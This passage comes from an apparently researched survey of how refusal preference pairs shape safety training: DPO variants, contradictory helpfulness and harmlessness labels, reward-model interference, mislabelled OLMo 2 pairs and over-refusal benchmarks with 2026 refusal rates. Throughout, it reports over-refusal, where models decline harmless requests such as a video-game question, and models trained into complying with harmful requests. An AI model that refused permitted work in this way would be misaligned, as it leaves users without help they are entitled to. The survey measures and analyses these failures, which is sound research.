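DOOR beats DPO in every column, but SFT alone accounts for most of the improvement in the first column. The term for the harmful answer seems to help more against optimized strings. On Gemma-2-2B, DOOR did worse than DPO against multi-turn attacks, which succeeded 52.5% of the time against DOOR and 44.6% against DPO. Both models refused more on XSTest when trained with W-DOOR, which puts extra weight on refusal words. This fits the earlier evidence about stock refusal sentences. Zhao and colleagues describe the last column as refusals of harmless prompts, but the original model's rate of 40.9% is very high and may include XSTest's unsafe prompts.

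Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability of the safe answers after a harmful opening, and found that it was lower after DPO than in the original model. The rejected answers were harmful and clearly different from the refusals, so displacement can occur even when the two answers in a pair aren't nearly identical. The displacement wasn't catastrophic here, since DPO still made most attacks less successful.

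### How different the two answers should be

Wang and colleagues got their best results by training on the model's own answers, but Razin and colleagues found that this made their models refuse less often. The most likely reason is that the starting models differed. Razin and colleagues' models already refused most requests, so there was often no complying answer to use as the rejected one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the reward model probably had both safe and unsafe answers to choose from more often. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models, they saw neither displacement nor a drop in refusals, so using answers from several models is not harmful in itself.

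The two similarity measures also differ in scope. CHES compares the two answers within a pair, while Wang and colleagues' classifier tests whether one rule can separate chosen from rejected answers across the whole dataset. The answers in every pair can be very different without any such rule existing, as long as each writer and each style appears about equally often among the chosen and rejected answers.

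Making the two answers as different as possible is therefore too crude a goal. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) selected safety pairs with large and varied differences between the model's representations of the two answers. Training on 11.6% of the 259,000 pairs produced most of the safety gain from the full set. That fits the evidence on displacement, but a large difference may consist partly of style. *DCRM* (2025) instead divides the gap in reward between the two answers by their total distance in wording and probability, so a pair scores well if most of the difference is the kind the developer wants. For safety data, this would favor a refusal and a complying answer in the same style, provided that the reward model measures harm and doesn't just give higher scores to apologies.

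Similar answers can also be useful if training doesn't force the model to rank them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses tied pairs to reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features, and selects the ties that should reduce it most. Two equally good refusals, one with an apology and one without, could form such a tie. The model would learn that the apology doesn't make a refusal better, without being trained to rate one refusal far below the other.

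The most obvious cue in refusal preference pairs is the refusal itself. If every chosen answer declines and every rejected one complies, a model can rank all the pairs correctly without reading the request. If the data also includes harmless requests for which the compliant answer is chosen and the refusal is rejected, the model can no longer rank every pair correctly from the answers alone.

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) used preference pairs to further train models that had already been through SFT. The pairs covered 10,000 harmful prompts, where the refusal was chosen, and 10,000 harmless prompts, where the helpful answer was chosen over a refusal.

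| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after DPO | Harmless prompts refused, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

Both rates fell in three models and rose in the fourth. The gap between them widened only in Qwen2.5-7B, by two points. DPO mostly changed how readily the models refused and hardly improved their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmful prompts came from a translated safety dataset and the harmless ones from a general collection, so the subject of a prompt may often have indicated the right label, as in the Helpful and Harmless dataset.

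## Contradictions between helpfulness and harmlessness labels

In Zbib and colleagues' data, the label depended only on whether the request was harmful. In data like Dai and colleagues', it also depends on whether the labellers were judging helpfulness or harmlessness, so the same two answers can get opposite labels.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a senator's home address. One answer supplies an address and the other declines, and each answer has separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

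| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an address | 9.63 | −30.25 |
| Declines | −0.46 | 15.13 |

The address wins on helpfulness by about 10 points, and the refusal wins on harmlessness by about 45. Both results can be correct because the labels measure different qualities. If a developer merges the two sets of labels, the model has to learn from contradictory preferences.

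### What contradictory labels do to the loss

Take a group of pairs that look alike to the model, each with a refusal and a complying answer. Let $p$ be the share in which the refusal is the chosen answer, and let $m$ be the refusal's score minus the complying answer's score. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$. Solving for $m$ gives the best margin:

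$$m^* = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Share of pairs that favor refusal | Best margin | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 |
| 100% | No limit | Approaches 0 |

When half the labels prefer the refusal and half prefer the compliant answer, a reward model does best by giving both the same score, so it learns nothing from these pairs about whether to refuse. When 70% prefer the refusal, it scores refusals slightly higher.

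In DPO, the margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios. An even split of labels therefore leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged from SFT, although both probabilities can still fall together through likelihood displacement. A small majority can shift the odds a lot. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of 0.85 means the refusal's odds against the complying answer have grown about 4,800-fold.

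These limits apply only if the model's input doesn't indicate which question the labeller was answering. Suppose half the labels come from each question, with helpfulness labels always favoring compliance and harmlessness labels always favoring refusal. If a feature of the prompt identifies the question correctly 90% of the time, the model can score refusals 2.2 points higher than compliance when the feature indicates the harmlessness question and 2.2 points lower when it indicates the helpfulness question. This lowers its loss from 0.693 to 0.325. This is an inference from the formula, and none of the studies in this section tested it directly.

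A model can fit both kinds of label by using any feature that separates them. That feature could be the harmfulness of the request, which the developer wants the model to learn, or it could be the subject or the vocabulary. The two halves of the Helpful and Harmless dataset have almost no subjects in common, so many features separate their labels. In Dai and colleagues' data, both labels apply to exactly the same texts, so no feature can separate them, and merging them would only make them cancel out.

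Bai and colleagues (2022) similarly suggested that their reward models might first identify whether a conversation came from the helpfulness or the harmlessness data, then score the replies accordingly. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn incidental patterns from the separate datasets that developers combine, such as a link between formatting and content. This makes the inference more plausible, although their finding isn't specific to refusals.

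### Training on one half of the data

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each mixture had about 42,000 comparisons, and the share of harmlessness data rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance (50%) on the other, so something they had learned led them to prefer the wrong answers there.

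Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data caused fewer problems for larger models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness loss ten times its original weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They thought larger models might be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

The imbalance also affected the chatbots that Bai and colleagues trained with these reward models. Early on, many of them gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a high harmlessness score, and learning when to use it is easier than learning to be helpful. The researchers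 partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

Tanwar and Atanasova repeated the comparison in 2026 with 54 reward models. They trained six small models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, separately on the harmless half, the helpful half and the full dataset, using three random seeds for each. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models gave the better answer the higher score. In the XSTest columns, the better answer is a refusal for 154 unsafe prompts and a helpful reply for 250 safe ones.

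| Training data | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | Dangerous requests, should refuse | Offensive requests, should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless half | 98.67% | 5.76% | 95.78% | 99.00% |
| Helpful half | 11.51% | 91.36% | 0.22% | 18.67% |
| Both halves | 86.08% | 63.91% | 41.56% | 87.00% |

The models trained on the harmless half scored the refusal higher for about 99% of the unsafe prompts and 94% of the safe ones, where refusal is the wrong choice. Those trained on the helpful half favored refusal for 12% and 9%. In both cases the request made almost no difference, and the models had mainly learned whether refusals are good or bad. The mixed models favored refusal for 86% of the unsafe prompts and 36% of the safe ones, a gap of 50 points.

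This is strong evidence that harmlessness pairs alone can fail to teach a reward model which requests to refuse. The model also needs examples in which helping is right, even though these seem to contradict the harmlessness pairs. The mixed models did well on offensive requests but worse than chance on dangerous ones, possibly because they still relied partly on vocabulary. Offensive requests tend to contain language common in the harmless half, while a dangerous request can read like an ordinary request for instructions. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't test this explanation.

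The paper puts more emphasis on what the mixed models lost. Across eight harmlessness tests, these models averaged 61%, compared with about 71% for the models trained on the harmless half. But most of those tests always reward refusal, so a model that favors refusing, whatever the request, scores well on them. On 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models did almost as well as the models trained on the helpful half, averaging about 50% compared with about 51%.

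The two researchers also calculated how much of the specialized models' behavior the mixed models kept. Of the cases that at least one specialized model got right, the mixed models got 62% right on the harmlessness tests and 57% on the helpfulness tests. This measure is flawed when one specialized model nearly always favors refusal and the other nearly always favors compliance, because one of them is then right in almost every case and the measure is close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. On the XSTest prompts that call for a refusal, for example, the measure is 86.4% and the ordinary accuracy is 86.1%.

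Results on the Helpful and Harmless dataset's own validation pairs are a clearer sign of interference. The smallest SmolLM2 model reached about 70% on each half when trained on that half alone, but only 64% when trained and tested on both. The largest reached 75% and 74% on the separate halves and 73% on both. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models handle the combined data better, although the GPT-2 models showed no such trend.

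Training on the harmless half also had an odd effect on tests of helpfulness. On a test set designed to catch judges that prefer polished but wrong answers, models trained on the harmless half were right 65% of the time, compared with only 23% for those trained on the helpful half. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute this difference to greater robustness. But on an easy set of ordinary instructions, the models trained on the harmless half chose the better answer only 18% of the time. A general preference for less polished answers would explain both results, and it could easily come from a dataset in which many of the chosen replies don't answer the question.

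### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the models. For each specialized model, they picked the 10% of neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) with the highest average activation on its own half of the data. The neurons shared by both sets made up about 50% of all the neurons in either set, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

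They then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models. Without the shared neurons, average accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons found only in the harmless set, or only in the helpful set, lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

To test whether the shared neurons served both goals in the same way, Tanwar and Atanasova copied activations into the mixed model, once from the model specialized for helpfulness and once from the one specialized for harmlessness. They scored each test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, while random neurons averaged +0.375. The researchers conclude that the two goals compete for the same neurons.

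The result is much weaker on helpfulness tests, at −0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones. The selection method is also crude, because a neuron can have a high average activation on nearly any text even if it has little to do with either goal. The two specialized models also give opposite results on most harmlessness tests, so it isn't very surprising that their activations push the mixed model in opposite directions.

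In another experiment, they switched off each model's most active neurons. In the models trained on the harmless half, this lowered the rate at which the models favored refusal from 99% to 71% on unsafe XSTest prompts, and from 94% to 67% on safe ones. Both rates fell by about the same amount, so these neurons may control a general preference for refusals. In the mixed models, the rate fell from 86% to 52% on unsafe prompts but barely changed on safe ones (36% to 39%). Some of the mixed models' most active neurons therefore seem to help distinguish the two kinds of request, although switching off a tenth of a model's neurons could also do more general damage.

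### Different people, different views of refusals

Labels can conflict even when no dataset labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven preference datasets by looking for consistent differences between paired answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two texts into a few recognizable features, and had a language model describe each feature. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

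In the Helpful and Harmless dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. But in data from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In many of the LMArena pairs with a strong refusal feature, one answer correctly declined a toxic request and the other produced unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

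The difference makes sense because Anthropic's workers were judging harm, while LMArena's users wanted an answer to a prompt they had written. Developers often combine several preference datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that such mixtures may contain contradictory signals. By the formula above, a model trained on such a mixture would learn a weak average of those signals, or whatever cue distinguishes one source from another.

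A small number of labels can greatly affect a reward model's safety score. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the LMArena data, and it scored 8.9% on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing gives 25%. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised the score to 46.2% without lowering its scores on the other parts. The safety score was still poor, but the gain shows that much of the problem came from identifiable pairs.

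### Contradictory pairs in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar problem in OLMo 2, a widely studied family of open models. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo 2, released the training data and versions of the models from before and after DPO. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with certain harmful requests that it had refused before. The effect depended on how the user phrased the request and was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

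The developers built the 378,000 DPO pairs automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. A single grade thus had to cover everything that makes an answer good, and a refusal was not guaranteed to be chosen when the request was harmful.

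To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO but not after it. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the complying answer, and they averaged these differences into one vector. They did the same subtraction for the chosen and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the vector.

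The pairs at the two ends of the ranking contradict each other. In one pair near the top, the chosen answer is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected answer declines to write it. In one near the bottom, the chosen answer declines to write an exaggerated insult and the rejected answer writes it. Some chosen refusals are also hard to defend, such as one near the bottom that declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. So the model learned from this data to comply with some harmful requests and to refuse some harmless ones.

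Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways and repeated the DPO training each time. They tested the resulting models on 120 prompts from real users.

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from four of the 20 models | 84% |

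Goodfire takes the effect of swapping as a sign that many of the pairs had the wrong label. The examples support this, but the 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Swapping removes the bad examples but also adds thousands of new pairs in which a refusal is chosen, so it would probably reduce compliance even if some of the original labels had been right. Swapping also slightly lowered scores on school mathematics problems, and both removing and swapping pairs slightly increased over-refusal.

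The last result also needs some caution. Xiao and Aranguri tried four ways of choosing which four models to remove, each giving a different set, and 84% is the best result. Removing four models may also have removed much more data than the other changes did. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37% of the pairs would have included an answer from one of the four, while the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs make up 8%.

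Compliance with harmful requests may also be unusually easy to trace to particular pairs, because the pairs that cause it show it so directly. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, researchers tried similar methods on other behaviors, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these behaviors, removing the data that the methods picked out worked no better than removing data at random.

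### Whether the goals themselves conflict

OLMo 2's contradictory pairs were avoidable. The request for a senator's address creates an unavoidable conflict, because no answer can both supply the address and protect the senator's privacy. Researchers disagree about which kind of case is more typical.

Some evidence suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) treats the trade-off in PKU-SafeRLHF as real and the most consequential of those it studies. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used DPO to train agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) in many configurations. Across configurations, safer agents were consistently less helpful ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training for both goals at once moved the agents along the same trade-off line without clearly improving both.

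But the same study also found that an agent could usually earn a perfect safety score and a high helpfulness score by using its tools to gather information and then offering the user clear options without acting on its own. This strategy is simple, and the training data included outputs from models that scored well on both goals. At least for some tasks, then, the goals were compatible and DPO failed to teach the model to meet both.

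Other studies find that the conflict varies with the data. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train models for one goal after another. Earlier training partly wore off with the Helpful and Harmless dataset, but harmlessness stayed stable with PKU-SafeRLHF. This is surprising because PKU-SafeRLHF is the dataset that can give the same pair opposite labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The Helpful and Harmless dataset uses different prompts for each goal, so switching from one kind of prompt to another can apparently weaken earlier training even when no labels directly contradict each other.

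*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents helpfulness and harmlessness as separate changes to a model's weights. The two changes pointed in somewhat similar directions, and combining them caused only mild trade-offs. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) also argues that improving one need not worsen the other. Results from *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of reward models and AI judges, fit this view, since GPT-4o judged 81% of pairs correctly on both goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of helpfulness, at 84%, but reached only 76% on harmlessness.

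Helpfulness and harmlessness labels may conflict partly because the data contains a narrow range of answers. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) gave more than 30% of a model's answers to safety prompts the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5. Sampling up to 64 answers per prompt did not raise the best helpfulness scores. If a model produces only bare refusals and harmful answers, preference pairs built from its answers will make the two goals look incompatible. The paper reports improvements on both after building the preference data differently.

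*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* gives an example of what such data would need. A user asks for help with a phishing website, and both answers decline, but one also offers guidance on a legitimate alternative. That answer gains far more in helpfulness than it loses in harmlessness. In another example, two refusals get conflicting scores only because of their phrasing. A filter that removes every pair with conflicting labels would discard both examples, along with the request for the senator's address, even though only the phrasing conflict is useless for training.

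### Separate labels as a remedy

Dai and colleagues collected helpfulness and safety labels separately, so no ranking had to combine the two judgments. This also made the work easier for the labellers. They agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness labels and 66.5% of the safety labels, but on only 61.7% when giving one overall preference. When the researchers checked a sample, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones.

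They trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model, in which a higher score means more harm, on the harmlessness labels. The cost model also used the labellers' judgment of whether each answer was safe in itself. If $C_w$ is the score of the more harmful answer and $C_b$ the score of the less harmful one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}} = -\log \sigma(C_w - C_b) - \log \sigma(s_w C_w) - \log \sigma(s_b C_b)$$

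where $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. The scores therefore have a fixed zero point, unlike those of an ordinary reward model, and the cost model can learn that both answers in a pair are harmful.

Reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximize the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above a set limit and falls when it is below, so training emphasizes harmlessness less once the model is safe enough. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

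After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also rated the model as much more helpful. Separate labels don't explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also added new attack prompts after the first round. The fairest comparison is from that first round, when they also collected a single overall preference for each pair of the same answers. Training on those overall preferences also made the model clearly more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than separate labels did.

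With separate labels, the developer still has to decide how much harm to accept, but does so by setting the cost limit instead of relying on each labeller's judgment. Under a strict enough limit, the model would decline to give the senator's address, however helpful the address might be. But a limit on average cost doesn't guarantee this for any single request, because many safe answers can offset one harmful one. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every answer, but switched to an average because the per-answer limit was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

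## Measuring over-refusal and tracing it to the training pairs

A model that refused every request would satisfy any limit on harmful answers, including the cost limit that Dai and colleagues set. Researchers therefore test models on harmless requests too, and report both refusal rates. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Here is how three imaginary models would score on it:

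| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Refuses 190 unsafe and 25 safe prompts | 95% | 90% | 92% |

The first model refuses every prompt, so it scores perfectly on unsafe prompts and zero on safe ones without telling them apart. Overall accuracy can hide this because it depends on the mix of prompts. If XSTest had only 50 safe prompts, a model that refused everything would be 80% accurate. The gap between the refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts is more informative. It is zero for a model that refuses everything or answers everything, and 85 points for the model in the last row.

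### Finding harmless prompts that models refuse

Models rarely refuse ordinary requests, so a test of over-refusal needs safe prompts that sound harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke", or a violent figure of speech. Others have a harmless target (killing weeds) or a safe setting such as a video game. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing as few words as possible in the safe ones, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. There are fewer unsafe prompts because each one in the discrimination and privacy groups is paired with two safe prompts. A model that answers a safe prompt and refuses its unsafe partner can't be reacting only to a word they share, such as "kill".

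Röttger and colleagues think most failures on XSTest come from oversensitivity to certain words, but one of their own examples doesn't quite fit. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with a safe setting. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to explain killing "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had evidently detected the game setting and still refused.

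By 2024, models such as Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of the safe XSTest prompts. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2024) automated the search for harder safe prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and turned each one into five prompts meant to sound harmful but be safe. Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed. The benchmark also has a set of about 600 toxic prompts and a hard subset of 1,319 safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected.

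Some of those rejections may have been correct. The three voting models accepted as safe 16% of the prompts that experts had labelled toxic, and Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the final 80,000 prompts are toxic. That is up to about 1,450 prompts, more than the entire hard subset. Selecting the hard subset from prompts that several models refused would also tend to pick out the mislabelled ones, so I would expect even a perfect model to refuse some of it.

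*FalseReject* (2025) extends the approach to 16,000 seemingly toxic queries in 44 categories. Several language models generated the queries in an adversarial exchange meant to make them varied and difficult. Many of the 29 models tested still refused too often.

All these prompts are artificial. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model, uses 100,000 random English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of the prompts may be harmful, so some refusals may be correct. The sample shows how often typical users meet a refusal, but it has too few borderline requests for them to affect the total much. For example, Beam had a lower compliance rate on harmless requests about safety-related topics, which can't be seen in the WildChat figures.

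### Deciding what counts as a refusal

When Röttger and colleagues asked Llama 2 for good ways of killing time at the airport, it first wrote that it could not promote "any harmful or illegal activities", then suggested safe and legal ways to pass the time. A search for stock phrases counts this answer as a refusal. A judge model reads the whole answer and may count it as compliance because of the suggestions. Röttger and colleagues labelled the answers by hand and called this one a partial refusal.

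They also scored the same answers with a phrase search and with GPT-4 as the judge. In the table, "system prompt" means the instructions the developer puts before the conversation.

| Model | Safe prompts: full refusals, by hand | Safe prompts: partial refusals, by hand | Safe prompts: phrase search | Safe prompts: GPT-4, full or partial | Unsafe prompts: full refusals, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
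| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 48.4% | 36% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 26.8% | 16% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 23.5% |
| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 13.2% | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Human labelling, GPT-4 classification and phrase search rank the models in the same order on safe prompts, but their refusal rates differ a lot. As a classifier, GPT-4 rarely recognized partial refusals. It also refused to classify 11 of Mistral's answers to unsafe prompts, apparently because they were so harmful. The phrase search found more refusals in GPT-4's answers than the human labellers did, even when the labellers' partial refusals are included. For example, it wrongly counted an answer about disposing of a dead hamster, which began "I'm sorry to hear about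 your hamster", as a refusal.

A phrase search can distort comparisons between newer models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from public safety tests. A phrase search gave refusal rates of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Claude Opus 5, while two judge models gave rates of 20.9% for GPT-5 mini and 11.5% for Opus 5. The phrase search makes GPT-5 mini look almost five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5, but the judges' figures suggest it is less than twice as likely. The methods differ because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 tends to decline in conversational language.

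Phrase searches miss many refusals in other models too. In a check of 200 answers from 32 models, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found that a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of 94 refusals. A judge model trained for the task matched the human labels 90% of the time, about as often as two human labellers agreed with each other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar 89.5% for another judge on XSTest answers. The human labellers disagreed with each other about some partly compliant answers that the judge labelled as refusals. In *RAW* (2026), two judges agreed on 89% of first replies in real conversations.

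A judge must also check whether an answer helps the user, since a harmless answer can still be unhelpful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tested fine-tuned Gemma models and usually found less over-refusal with LlamaGuard-3, a classifier for harmful content, than with a phrase search. *Refuse without Refusal* instructed human labellers to count an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the main information. Because studies use so many definitions of refusal, differences of a few percentage points between them mean little.

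### The dose experiment in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues used SFT with LoRA to test how both kinds of error change as a developer adds refusals. Each training set combined the same 20,000 Alpaca instructions with 0 to 2,000 safety examples. The main results are for LLaMA 7B, and two other models behaved similarly.

Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked. Harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. Even 2,000 examples changed scores on three general benchmarks by less than two points. The harm scores came from a scoring model trained only on attempts to provoke harm, which wrongly rated many ordinary answers as harmful. The researchers trained a second scoring model with helpful examples added and found the same pattern.

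The model gave more needlessly cautious replies to 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest as the number of safety examples in its training set grew. With 2,000 safety examples, only 9% of the training set, it did so on more than half of the prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the data had too few prompts that sound harmful but are safe. Xue and colleagues' later experiment with matched harmless examples supports this.

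In the same paper, Bianchi and colleagues turned questions such as "How do I break into a house?" into instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." When they trained on the original questions instead, the model complied more often with harmful instructions. Both sets covered the same topics, so what the model learned depended on the form of the requests as well as their topics.

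The experiment tested old models on only fifty prompts, and the right number of safety examples for one model and dataset is a poor guide to the right number for another. Developers today also have better options than adding more of the same refusals.

### Refusal rates in 2026

Jordan's tests from August 2026 give independent refusal rates for fairly recent models. The table shows the share of prompts that each model declined in its own words. An answer counts as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one.

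| Model | XSTest, safe | OR-Bench hard subset, safe | FalseReject, safe | HarmBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

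XSTest's safe prompts are now too easy to distinguish these models from one another. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them in 2023, while none of the six models refuses more than 2.8%. XSTest has been public for years, so developers may have trained on similar prompts, and the improvement may not fully extend to other safe prompts. The much higher refusal rates on FalseReject are consistent with this.

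Refusal rates on the hard subset of OR-Bench have also dropped sharply since 2024, when Cui and colleagues measured 91.0% for Claude 3 Opus and 88.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But these older figures are inflated, because the researchers chose prompts that models of that time refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset but 73% of the full set. The drop is also not universal. GPT-4o refused 6.7% in 2024, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol two years later, and Llama-3.1-70B refused 3.0%.

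Models that refuse more harmful prompts still tend to refuse more harmless ones. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rates. The six newer models rank in almost the same order by refusal rate on the OR-Bench hard subset as on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The first version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused 57.4% of the hard subset and the last refused 12.7%, but the last version also refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. A model can therefore have a lower over-refusal rate because it refuses fewer prompts of every kind.

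Developers' reports for 2026 mostly describe over-refusal as rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In cybersecurity coding tasks, though, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects. Companies design these tests themselves, so their results are hard to compare with each other or with public benchmarks.

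### Which refusals come from the pairs

None of these rates shows what refusal preference pairs taught a model, because a deployed chatbot can refuse for several other reasons.

The system prompt also affects how often a model refuses safe prompts. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's original system prompt, its full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%, with the same weights. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers made GPT-3.5-turbo reject about 55 percentage points more harmless prompts, but raised Mistral Large's rate by only about 10 points. This difference suggests that a system prompt can bring out a tendency learned in training, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Developers also use system prompts to correct finished models. Anthropic addressed some weaknesses in Mythos 5's and Fable 5's answers about self-harm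 and child safety largely by changing the system prompt on its website.

A separate classifier can block a request before the model answers. In Jordan's tests, a classifier blocked 794 prompts to Opus 5, and the model refused 790. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model refused another 6.2%. Anyone who measured only the total would have attributed a refusal rate of almost 24% to the model, although the classifier caused about three quarters of it.

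According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Because they are the same model, if Fable blocks a harmless biology question that Mythos answers, the training pairs can't explain the difference. OpenAI also combines trained refusals with classifiers and offline detection.

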